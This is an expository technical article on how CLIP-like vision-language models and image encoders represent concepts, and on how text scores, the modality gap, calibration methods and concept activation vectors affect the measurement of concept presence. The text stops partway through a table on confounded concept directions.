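# How CLIP and similar vision-language models represent concepts, and how a concept's presence in an image is measured

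## Concepts, embeddings and the two kinds of image network

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers in a common format, so a program can compare an image with a phrase by arithmetic. Researchers use CLIP and its successors to check photographs for properties that nobody labelled in advance.

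To check whether a photograph of a small brown bird shows a striped belly, a program built on CLIP feeds the photograph to one network and the words "striped belly" to the other, and gets back a single number, such as 0.28. Designers of concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict a class from such numbers alone, often treat a high number as evidence that the stripes are there. Whether they are right depends on what the two networks learned and on exactly what the designers want to know.

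A *concept* is a property or thing that people can name and look for in an image, such as "wing", "striped" or "red wing". *Concept presence* means that a human annotator would judge the concept to be visible in the image. For example, the concept "striped belly" is absent from a photograph of a bird with its back to the camera, even if the species usually has a striped belly.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

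An *embedding* is the vector, usually several hundred numbers long, that a network produces for an image or a text. Training tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings. *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that maps two different photographs of cats to neighbouring points. An individual number in the vector may not correspond to anything a person could name.

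The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The dot product $x \cdot y$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. CLIP first scales every vector to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

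### CLIP's two encoders and its loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built two versions of CLIP's image encoder in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, and the other is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares and processes them together. The text encoder, also a transformer, reads a caption of up to 76 word fragments, and its output at the end-of-text position represents the whole caption. A learned matrix projects each encoder's output into the shared space, and CLIP then scales the result to length one.

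Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first tried to train a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. They switched to matching captions to images because a network trained on that task learned to recognise object classes about four times as efficiently as their best word-predicting baseline.

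A batch of three pairs is enough to show how matching works. Suppose the images show the bird, a car and a cat, and the encoders currently produce these invented cosine similarities:

| | "a small bird with a striped belly" | "a red car by a fence" | "a cat asleep on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird image | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Car image | 0.14 | **0.29** | 0.16 |
| Cat image | 0.18 | 0.17 | **0.28** |

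The three real pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other six pairings are wrong. Training raises the diagonal relative to the rest by minimising a contrastive loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's loss for a batch of $N$ pairs as

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

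where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $t$ is a learned multiplier that stretches the differences between cosines. The fraction on the left runs along a row of the table and measures how well the image picks out its caption. The one on the right runs down a column and measures how well the caption picks out its image.

Radford and colleagues started $t$ at about 14.3. Multiplying the cosines in the bird's row by this value gives 4.3, 2.1 and 2.9. Their exponentials are about 73, 9 and 17, so the correct caption has 74% of the total, and its loss, the negative logarithm of 0.74, is roughly 0.31. The average loss over all rows and columns is also 0.31. If the encoders gave every caption the same cosine, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. The training program then adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the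 next batch. During training $t$ can grow to a maximum of 100, at which the same cosines would give the correct caption more than 99.99% of the total.

Adding 0.2 to every entry of the table leaves the loss unchanged, because only differences within a row or column count. The loss therefore does not set a level of cosine similarity at which a concept counts as present. It rewards encoding a concept only if that helps separate one pair from the others in the batch. If the other pairs show a car and a cat, "bird" is enough, and the vectors do not need to encode the belly. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, and each batch contains over a billion wrong pairings. Other birds will often appear in a batch that large, so finer details can start to reduce the loss. But the loss also treats every other caption in the batch as false of the image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues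 call noisy and imperfect. If two photographs show striped bellies, training pushes each away from the other's caption, even where that caption describes it correctly.

Zhai and colleagues replaced this loss in SigLIP, which treats each pairing of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no problem. The probability of a match is $\sigma(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $b$ is a learned offset. The offset gives SigLIP's cosines a fixed reference point, but only for judging whether a whole caption belongs to an image. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added caption writing and two kinds of training on images alone.

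Other groups have repeated CLIP's training on public data, most prominently in OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP models train on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the dataset's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to filter it. CLIP and OpenCLIP are therefore not fully independent, and a quirk that appears in both may have a common source. Here, "CLIP-like" means OpenCLIP, SigLIP and their successors.

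### Image networks trained without captions

A *standard image network* is an image encoder trained without captions. The older training method uses class labels. People sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, most often the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, which has roughly 1.3 million training images, and the network learns to output the right category. Its last layer holds one weight vector per category, and the vector fed into that layer serves as the image's embedding. The other method uses images alone. Some versions train the network to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same photograph, and others train it to fill in hidden parts of an image. DINOv2, a widely used encoder of this type, combines both ideas.

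Either kind of network may well encode stripes and bellies, since these features help to tell pictures apart, but neither has a vector for the phrase "striped belly" or a text encoder that could make one. An ImageNet classifier has weights only for its 1,000 categories, and a network trained on images alone has no named outputs. To test either network for the concept, a researcher has to supply something extra, typically example photographs with and without it.

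### Concept scores, and three questions to keep apart

A *concept vector* is a direction in embedding space that stands for a concept. A *concept score* measures how strongly an embedding points along that direction. With concept vector $v$ and image embedding $x$, both of length one, the score is $s = v \cdot x$. When $v$ is the embedding of a phrase, $s$ is a *text score*. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes text scoring as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The classifier takes the dot product of the image embedding with the embedding of each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the caption with the largest result. Concept vectors can also come from example images, or from a procedure that breaks embeddings into components.

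In practice, text scores fall within a narrow range. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports CLIP scores from about 0.25 to 0.31 for phrases like "a black coloured wing" and "a rufous coloured crown". Even correct matches score low, partly because image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

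People use such scores to answer three different questions: whether the bird's striped belly is in the image, whether one can recover it from the embedding, and whether the model uses it when naming the species.

Presence in the image is a matter for human eyes, and no property of the network bears on it.

A concept is recoverable if some simple readout of the embedding separates images that contain it from images that do not. Uselis and colleagues use only linear readouts because a powerful enough readout could memorise the answers for any encoder that gives different images different vectors, which would make the test uninformative. The text score is one linear readout among many, so a poor text score does not prove that the embedding lacks information about the concept.

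A concept score can also predict an image's class very well without reliably measuring the concept. Kazmierczak and colleagues plotted CLIP's scores for "pointy-eared" over a set of cat and car photographs and found two peaks, one at low scores for cars and one at high scores for cats. They interpreted the peaks as images without and with pointy ears. That may be correct, but every pointy ear in this set belongs to a cat, so a score that responded only to "cat" would produce the same two peaks.

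Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention, because use is a causal matter. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of a range of frozen networks, including CLIP, to tell ten classes apart. All of them exceeded 90% accuracy. The researchers then added random noise to either the object or the background and measured how far accuracy fell. On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more, but for birds and ships, noise in the background often had the larger effect. Networks with contrastive training, including CLIP, were less sensitive to the object relative to the background than comparable networks trained on labels. A model can evidently name a bird while relying on the sky or branches behind it, and the bird's belly could then have no effect on the prediction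 even if it is in plain view and recoverable from the embedding.

### Datasets with human labels

To test concept scores, researchers need images in which people have recorded what is visible. One such collection is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as a striped belly. Most attributes concern the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, with codes such as "has_belly_pattern::solid" and "has_wing_pattern::striped", both of which appear in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023). Paid online workers judged which attributes were present, and Wah and colleagues warn that these labels contain more error and subjectivity than the species names. According to the readme in GitHub's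 copy of the dataset, workers also recorded how certain they were, and a separate file gives, for each species, the percentage of the time that people judged an attribute present. Because these percentages describe species, they cannot establish whether a particular photograph shows the attribute. Caltech also warns on the dataset's official page that its test images may overlap with the training images of ImageNet networks.

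AwA2, introduced in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), contains 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. Its 85 attributes, which include "furry" and "has claws" (*Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition*, 2017), are labelled only by class. Every image of a clawed species therefore counts as positive for claws, even when grass hides the feet.

Moayeri and colleagues assembled RIVAL10 for their noise experiments. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, each labelled for 18 attributes, with an outline of the region where each attribute appears. The team tested the annotators on images with known answers. Of the attributes that workers marked as present, 81% were correct, and workers found 84% of the attributes that were there. A second pass, in which workers drew the outlines, removed some of the false positives, but the labels used as "ground truth" still contain errors.

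CelebA labels 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, according to *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022). COCO, introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), marks 2.5 million individual objects of 91 types in 328,000 everyday scenes, so it suits questions about whole objects that appear among other objects. PartImageNet++ has the widest coverage of object parts. For *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts by hand in 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, producing 406,364 outlines.

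### Accuracy, AUC and F1

Suppose annotators find a striped belly in 100 of 1,000 bird photographs. *Accuracy* is the share of images on which a method's yes-or-no answer matches the annotators'. A method that always answers "absent" would have an accuracy of 90% without detecting any of the striped bellies.

*F1* counts only what happens around the positives. It combines precision, the share of "present" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the method finds:

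$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct "present" answers, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases. The method that always answers "absent" has no correct detections, so its F1 is 0. Suppose a real concept score flags 150 photographs, of which 80 show a striped belly and 70 are false alarms, and misses 20 others that show one. Its accuracy is 91%, barely better than always answering "absent", but its F1 is 160/250, or 0.64.

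Both measures need a threshold above which a score counts as "present", but *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1. A method that gives every image the same score, as "always absent" does, gets 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, prefer AUC to accuracy because many concepts are rare and some methods output similarities instead of yes-or-no answers.

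Because AUC is calculated without a threshold, it doesn't help in choosing one. If every striped belly scored 0.27 or more and every plain one 0.26 or less, the AUC would be a perfect 1. But someone with a single photograph that scored 0.28 still couldn't tell whether the belly was striped without knowing that the threshold should lie between 0.26 and 0.27.

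## Scoring a concept by comparing an image with text

The designer's choices of wording and scaling can change the text score for "striped belly" even when the photograph stays the same.

### From a phrase to a yes or no

The designer first puts the phrase into a template, which is fixed text with a blank. The template "a photo of a {}" turns "bird with a striped belly" into "a photo of a bird with a striped belly", which is closer to the captions CLIP trained on. The program then scales the embeddings of this text and the image to length one and takes their dot product as the text score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the program reports the concept as present.

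Changing the template changes the text embedding and therefore every score. *DEFTS* (2026) compares the bare class name, "a photo of a {class}" and a set of hand-written templates. CLIP classified images more accurately with better templates. The template had much less effect on a second classifier, which kept only the part of each image embedding that lies in the space spanned by the text embeddings. This classifier assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. A better template therefore seems to improve the position of the text embedding without much changing what can be read from the image.

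Some images also match the template better than others. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) measures this by comparing each image with the blank sentence "a photo of a {}". Images closer to the blank sentence also scored higher for the completed sentences, whatever the class name. Part of a high score for "a photo of a bird with a striped belly" can therefore come from the words "a photo of a".

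Many designers write several captions per concept and combine their embeddings. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of a set of captions and scales the result to length one. Averaging partly cancels the quirks of individual wordings and keeps what all the captions share.

Averaging sentence embeddings also raises the scores. Suppose two sentences score 0.24 and 0.26 on a photograph, and their embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The average of the two embeddings has length √0.9, or about 0.95. Scaling it back to length one raises the score from the mean of 0.25 to about 0.264, which is higher than either sentence's own score. A threshold chosen for one sentence is therefore no longer suitable, and the increase differs between concepts because some sets of sentences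 vary more than others.

Other methods select or weight templates automatically. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) gives more weight to templates that suit the dataset. Its weighted average beat an equal average on ImageNet, four ImageNet variants and eleven fine-grained datasets. *SAGE* (2025) picks templates separately for each image, keeping those that separate the candidate classes most clearly. Both methods are designed for classification, where one of the listed classes is correct. Clear separation may not show that a concept is present, since a template could sharply separate "striped belly" from "plain belly" on a photograph of a bird's back.

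### The modality gap

Even with a good template, a text embedding lies far from the images it describes. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions from COCO and found the images and the texts in two completely separate regions. They measure the modality gap as the difference between the centres of these regions,

$$\Delta = m_I - m_T$$

where $m_I$ is the average image embedding and $m_T$ the average text embedding. In CLIP this difference has length 0.82. For comparison, two opposite embeddings of length one are 2 apart. Later models have the gap too, including SigLIP, according to *BiCLIP* (2026).

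CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings each occupy a narrow region of the space. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.47 between two image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings. Random directions would average about 0. For vectors of length one, the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of their mean, so nearly half the squared length of a typical image embedding comes from a component that all images share.

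Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied CLIP's embeddings before they are scaled to length one, in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*. The image embeddings lie in one thin, tilted ellipsoidal shell and the text embeddings in another, and neither shell is centred near the origin. The distance from the origin to the centre is 0.94 times the overall spread for images and 1.03 times for texts. Those ratios imply an average cosine of about 0.47 between images and 0.51 between texts, the same values that Liang and colleagues measured. A few of the 512 numbers in each embedding account for most of the separation between images and texts, and a linear classifier using only two of them distinguished COCO images from captions without error.

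The gap between image and text embeddings exists before training begins. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and that a different random initialization gives a different cone. Training then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in a CLIP model trained from an ordinary initialization, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in one where the team had almost removed the gap before training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes more of the gap to contrastive training itself, because a gap remained in a simulation designed to exclude the other proposed causes.

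It is less clear why the loss favours a gap. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose at the trained multiplier of 100 but fell when the multiplier was low enough. In a small simulation, the gap no longer lowered the loss once they removed the mismatched pairs, in which an image lay closer to the wrong caption than to its own.

Levi and Gilboa offer a related explanation of the gap. An embedding near the mean of an off-centre shell is moderately similar to everything, which limits the penalty when another caption in the batch also fits the image. They predicted that common themes would lie nearer the mean than rare ones, and their COCO examples support this. An image can be more or less common than its caption, and separate shells let training adjust each one's distance from its mean independently. Other researchers attribute the gap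 to images and captions containing unequal amounts of information.

The gap is only part of the reason matched pairs score low. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance between image and text is $2 - 2\,x\cdot y$. Its average over matched pairs is at least the squared gap, 0.82² = 0.67, so the average matched score is at most 1 − 0.67/2, or 0.66. Actual matches score nearer 0.3, which corresponds to a squared distance of 1.4. The gap accounts for just under half of that. The rest arises because an image and its caption differ from their respective averages in different directions, so correct matches would still score well below 1 if the gap were closed.

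### Four parts of a text score

The averages also distort comparisons between scores. Write an image embedding as the average image plus a deviation, $x = m_I + a$, and a text embedding as the average text plus a deviation, $y = m_T + b$. Multiplying out gives

$$x\cdot y = \underbrace{m_I\cdot m_T}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{m_I\cdot b}_{\text{concept offset}} + \underbrace{a\cdot m_T}_{\text{image offset}} + \underbrace{a\cdot b}_{\text{signal}}$$

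The constant, which doesn't affect any ranking, is the average score over all pairings of an image with a text, whether or not they match. It is about 0.15 for COCO, based on Liang and colleagues' figures, since $\|\Delta\|^2 = \|m_I\|^2 + \|m_T\|^2 - 2\,m_I\cdot m_T$ and (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.67)/2 is about 0.15.

The concept offset depends only on the phrase. A phrase whose embedding lies closer to the average image embedding has a higher offset, which raises its score on every image by the same amount. This can distort the ranking of concepts within one image, but it doesn't change the ranking of images for one concept, so it doesn't affect that concept's AUC.

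The image offset depends only on the photograph. It raises or lowers that photograph's scores for all phrases by the same amount, so it doesn't change how concepts rank within the image, but it can distort how images rank for one concept. Only the signal depends on the specific combination of photograph and phrase.

Suppose, in an invented example, that photograph A scores 0.24 for "wing" and 0.20 for "striped belly". By raw score, the wing is the better match. Over the training photographs, however, "wing" has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while "striped belly" has a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Standardising a score means subtracting the concept's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

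$$\frac{0.24-0.25}{0.02} = -0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.20-0.17}{0.01} = 3$$

The order reverses, with photograph A scoring slightly below average for "wing" and far above average for "striped belly". The next table splits the scores into their four parts and adds photograph B.

| | Constant | Concept offset | Image offset | Signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "wing" | 0.21 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
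| A, "striped belly" | 0.21 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.20 |
| B, "striped belly" | 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.18 |

In photograph A, the concept offsets make "wing" score highest, although "striped belly" has the stronger signal. Photograph B has a stronger signal for "striped belly" than A does, but its image offset gives it a lower score. Standardising does not correct the comparison between photographs, since B's score becomes 1 and A's is still 3.

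Image search with CLIP has a problem that resembles a large image offset. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) describes "hub" images, which CLIP retrieves for many captions that do not match them. For one of OpenAI's CLIP models, hubs account for 41% of the cases on COCO in which a caption retrieves the wrong image. Ranking photographs by their score for "striped belly" is the same kind of search, so it could have the same problem.

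### Subtracting the averages

Mean-centring subtracts $m_I$ from every image embedding and $m_T$ from every text embedding. This removes the constant and both offsets, leaving only $a\cdot b$. Canizales and colleagues centre embeddings this way and then take cosines, so their scores can be negative. The cosine also divides by the lengths of $a$ and $b$, which can reorder images again if some lie much further from the average than others.

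A centred score is relative to the images and phrases that went into the averages. If $m_T$ is the average over the concept list itself, the deviations $b$ add up to zero, and so do the signals within any image. With only two phrases on the list, photograph A's +0.02 for "striped belly" forces −0.02 for "wing", even if both are clearly visible. A longer list loosens this constraint. Also, if every training photograph shows a wing, the average image already contains "wing", and many photographs that show a wing will get a negative score for it.

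Centring clearly helps when one search covers both images and text documents. Because of the modality gap, a text query lies closer to texts than to images, so irrelevant texts can outrank relevant images. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) removes the texts' advantage by subtracting each modality's mean embedding, and *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) reports that centring and rescaling significantly improve such searches.

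Centring has worked less well when a program only compares images with texts. Liang and colleagues gained a little accuracy on several datasets by changing the size of the gap between image and text embeddings, but whether widening or narrowing it worked better depended on the dataset. Widening the gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects, from 90.1% to 90.8%, and narrowing it raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5%. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing the gap after training can make performance worse.

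Alomari and colleagues found that removing the gap between image and text embeddings made retrieval worse on every CLIP model they tested. They looked for directions along which image and text embeddings agree more for the strongest wrong matches than for correct pairs. The top two lined up with the gap and with the mean shared by images and texts. On every model, deleting these two directions made retrieval worse, but shrinking them by 10% made it better. The directions must therefore carry useful content as well as bias.

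Their full method shrinks a quarter of all directions. It improved COCO retrieval on all 21 CLIP models tested, and the median share of failed caption searches that ended on a hub fell from 28% to 19%. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), removing components that are active for only one modality closed the gap without reducing performance. These experiments measured retrieval or classification, so centring still needs to be tested for concept detection on images with concept labels.

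### Rescaling each concept

A simpler correction changes the scores instead of the embeddings. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) standardises each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A concept's mean score over the training images is $m_I\cdot y$, so its standardised score is $a\cdot y$ divided by the standard deviation of its scores. This removes the expansion's constant and concept offset and puts all concepts on a similar scale, but the image offset remains in $a\cdot y$.

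These operations preserve the order of images when ranked by their scores for one concept, but they can change the order of concepts within an image, as photograph A shows. Shang and colleagues' statement that the operations do not affect "the relative order of concepts" is therefore true only of the order of images.

Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest training scores instead:

$$z = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

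*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) applies min-max scaling to each concept's scores before classification, so that every training score falls between 0 and 1. Like standardising, this removes the constant and the concept offset but leaves the image offset. It is more sensitive to unusual images than standardising is, because the lowest and highest training scores set the whole scale. If training scores for "striped belly" run from 0.15 to 0.21, photograph A's score of 0.20 becomes 0.83. If the training set also includes an unusual photograph that scores 0.27, A's score becomes 0.42.

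Neither method shows whether a concept is present in an image. Photograph A's −0.5 for "wing" means only that it scores a little below the average bird photograph. Nearly all bird photographs show a wing, so photograph A may well show one too. Conversely, even if no training photograph contains a striped belly, min-max scaling still gives one of them a score of 1, and standardising gives some of them scores well above 0.

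### Mixtures and learned presence indicators

Instead of rescaling the scores, one can model how they are distributed. In CLIP-QDA, Kazmierczak and colleagues treat the scores as a mixture of Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions of statistics, with one Gaussian per class:

$$p(z) = \sum_{c} p_c\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $z$ is the list of an image's concept scores, $p_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the list of average scores for that class, and $\Sigma_c$ describes how the scores vary together. Fitting requires class labels but not concept labels. The method assigns a new image to the class that makes its scores most probable.

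With two classes and one concept, this produces a threshold. Suppose car photographs average 0.20 for "pointy-eared", cat photographs average 0.24, and both have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the classes are equally common, the threshold is 0.22, where the curves cross, and a photograph with a higher score is more likely to show a cat. If 90% of the photographs show cars, the threshold rises to about 0.2255, because stronger evidence is needed to conclude that a photograph shows a cat.

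The mixture reduces the effect of both offsets to some extent. Each class has its own averages, computed from the same raw scores, so adding a fixed amount to every score for one concept doesn't change any classification. An image offset raises or lowers many scores together, and since $\Sigma_c$ captures how scores vary together, the classifier can give this shared variation less weight.

But each Gaussian represents a class, so the threshold of 0.22 separates cats from cars, whether or not the ears are visible. With 200 bird species, there would be 200 Gaussians, and none would represent "striped belly visible".

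Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, add an explicit on-off switch for each concept. For concept $j$, the model computes a probability from the image embedding $x$ and a learned vector $w_j$, draws a 0 or 1 with that probability, and multiplies the text score $s_j$ by it:

$$r_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(x\cdot w_j)\big), \qquad \tilde{s}_j = r_j\, s_j$$

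A linear classifier then predicts the class from the switched scores $\tilde{s}_j$. Multiplying by 0 removes the whole text score, including its offsets, and multiplying by 1 leaves all four parts of the score unchanged, so the switch selects scores without correcting them.

Panousis and colleagues train the switches on class labels, with an added term that controls how many concepts stay on. A switch being on therefore means that its concept helps classify the image. The switch for "wing" may stay off for a photograph of a winged bird because nearly every species has visible wings, so the concept does little to distinguish them. The switch for "striped belly" may turn on for a bird seen from behind if the embedding indicates a species that usually has one. Whether a switch turns on also depends on $w_j$, which is learned from the classification task and has no built-in connection to the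 phrase.

### Softmax and sigmoid

A program can also convert the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax used in CLIP's training loss, which divides 100% among the candidate phrases. If the program multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, photograph A's scores of 0.24 for "wing" and 0.20 for "striped belly" become 98% and 2%. Subtracting the concept offsets beforehand gives "striped belly" the 98% instead. The image offset doesn't affect the probabilities, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

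These percentages add up to 100 whatever the photograph shows. A photograph of a bird with a visible wing and a visible striped belly cannot get a high value for both, and a photograph of a car would still have 100% divided between "wing" and "striped belly". The values also depend on which concepts are in the list. Adding "beak" with a score of 0.25 lowers the value for "wing" from 98% to 27%, even though the picture is the same. A softmax suits a question with exactly one correct answer, such as which species a bird belongs to, but not concepts that can appear together.

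SigLIP, by Zhai and colleagues, scores each phrase separately with a sigmoid, so the phrases don't compete. With an invented multiplier of 100 and an offset of −21, "wing" gets σ(24 − 21), or 95%, and "striped belly" gets σ(20 − 21), or 27%. Adding "beak" to the list changes neither value, and a photograph can score high for all the concepts or for none.

However, SigLIP uses the same offset $b$ for all phrases, so in this example every concept reaches 50% at a cosine of 0.21. That is two standard deviations below the training mean for "wing" and four above its own for "striped belly". The offset can compensate for the constant, but not for a concept offset that differs from phrase to phrase. Training may keep these differences small for complete captions, but not necessarily for short attribute phrases.

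Researchers often discard this independence. *BiCLIP* notes that classification with SigLIP typically applies a softmax over the candidate classes. The softmax cancels the offset and makes the probabilities depend on the list of candidates again.

### Setting a threshold for one phrase

Without a list of alternatives, a program needs another way to decide which scores count as high. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) addresses this for three-dimensional scenes, where a user types one phrase and the program must mark the matching parts of the scene and reject the rest. Each small element of the scene has a CLIP embedding. The method first subtracts the scene's average embedding and rescales the directions using a fixed bank of reference words. It then averages the 1,000 highest scores for the phrase and subtracts half of that average from all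 the phrase's scores. This lowers the scores of phrases that score high everywhere, much as removing a concept offset would, without changing how the scene elements rank.

Finally, the method compares the phrase with generic reference words processed through the same steps. It subtracts the highest reference score from the phrase's score and accepts the element if the difference reaches a threshold. The subtraction cancels any offset that belongs to the element, because the offset appears in both scores. The method uses one threshold for all scenes and phrases in a dataset, but each dataset and embedding type needs its own. *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (2024) similarly balances a query's score against auxiliary phrases that name common objects. In both methods, the decision depends on which comparison phrases the designer supplies.

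Another approach sets the threshold using images that contain none of the concepts. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) uses 5,000 images of handwritten digits. It records each image's highest score over the concept phrases, then adds the standard deviation of these highest scores to their maximum. The threshold averaged 0.274 with 20 phrases, 0.284 with 40 and 0.303 with 200. It has to rise with the number of phrases because each added phrase gives an image another chance of scoring high by accident. Photograph A's score of 0.20 for "striped belly" is below all three thresholds, although it is three standard deviations above the mean for that phrase.

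Handwritten digits are also easy negatives. Hard negatives for a striped belly include plain-bellied birds of similar species and striped birds facing away from the camera. Someone has to label photographs like these before they can be used for calibration, and even with corrected offsets, the scores may not separate images with the concept from images without it. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared such images and found that in 40–50% of cases, CLIP did not score the concept higher where it was present.

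## Learning a concept direction from example images

A designer who has labelled photographs can learn a concept's direction from them instead of from text. This is useful when the text embedding of "striped belly" points in the wrong direction, because no choice of threshold can correct the resulting score. Learning from photographs also works for standard image networks, which have no text encoder.

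### Concept activation vectors and differences of means

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. To build one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a second set of random photographs. The network turns each photograph into a vector $x$, which can come from any of its layers. A linear classifier then learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that, as far as possible,

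$$w\cdot x + b > 0 \ \text{ for striped photographs}, \qquad w\cdot x + b < 0 \ \text{ for the others}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The points where $w\cdot x + b = 0$ form a flat boundary between the two sets, and $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary. Scaling $w$ to length one gives the concept vector $v$, and a new photograph's concept score is $v\cdot x$.

A simpler method skips the classifier and subtracts the average negative example from the average positive one:

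$$v = m_+ - m_-$$

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, stripes add 1 to the first, and the photograph's brightness is added to both. A striped photograph with brightness 2 has the embedding (3, 2), and a plain one with brightness 3 has (3, 3). Over many photographs, brightness averages out, so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is what stripes add. But this direction gives both photographs a score of 3. A classifier can find the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the brightness and scores them 1 and 0. This direction separates every striped photograph from every plain one, although stripes have no effect on the second number.

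Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this trade-off in image classifiers. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds with chosen parts. This gave them each image with and without the concept, so they could compute the true direction from the pairs. Differences of means aligned better with the true direction in every convolutional layer of the network they examined most closely, while classifier weights better separated images with the concept from those without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present, as in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, and differences of means for studying how the concept affects the network's output.

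### How a confound enters

Both methods depend on the example photographs. Suppose a designer wants a vector for "red" and uses photographs of red berries as the positives. Most of them also show green leaves. The negatives are street scenes with little of either colour. For simplicity, suppose the embedding has only two numbers, the amount of red and the amount of green. The positives average (0.8, 0.6) and the negatives (0.2, 0.1), so the difference of means is (0.6, 0.5).

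| Photograph | Embedding (red, green) | Score with street scenes as negatives | Score with leaves as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn, all green with no red | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Red car, no green | (0.8, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

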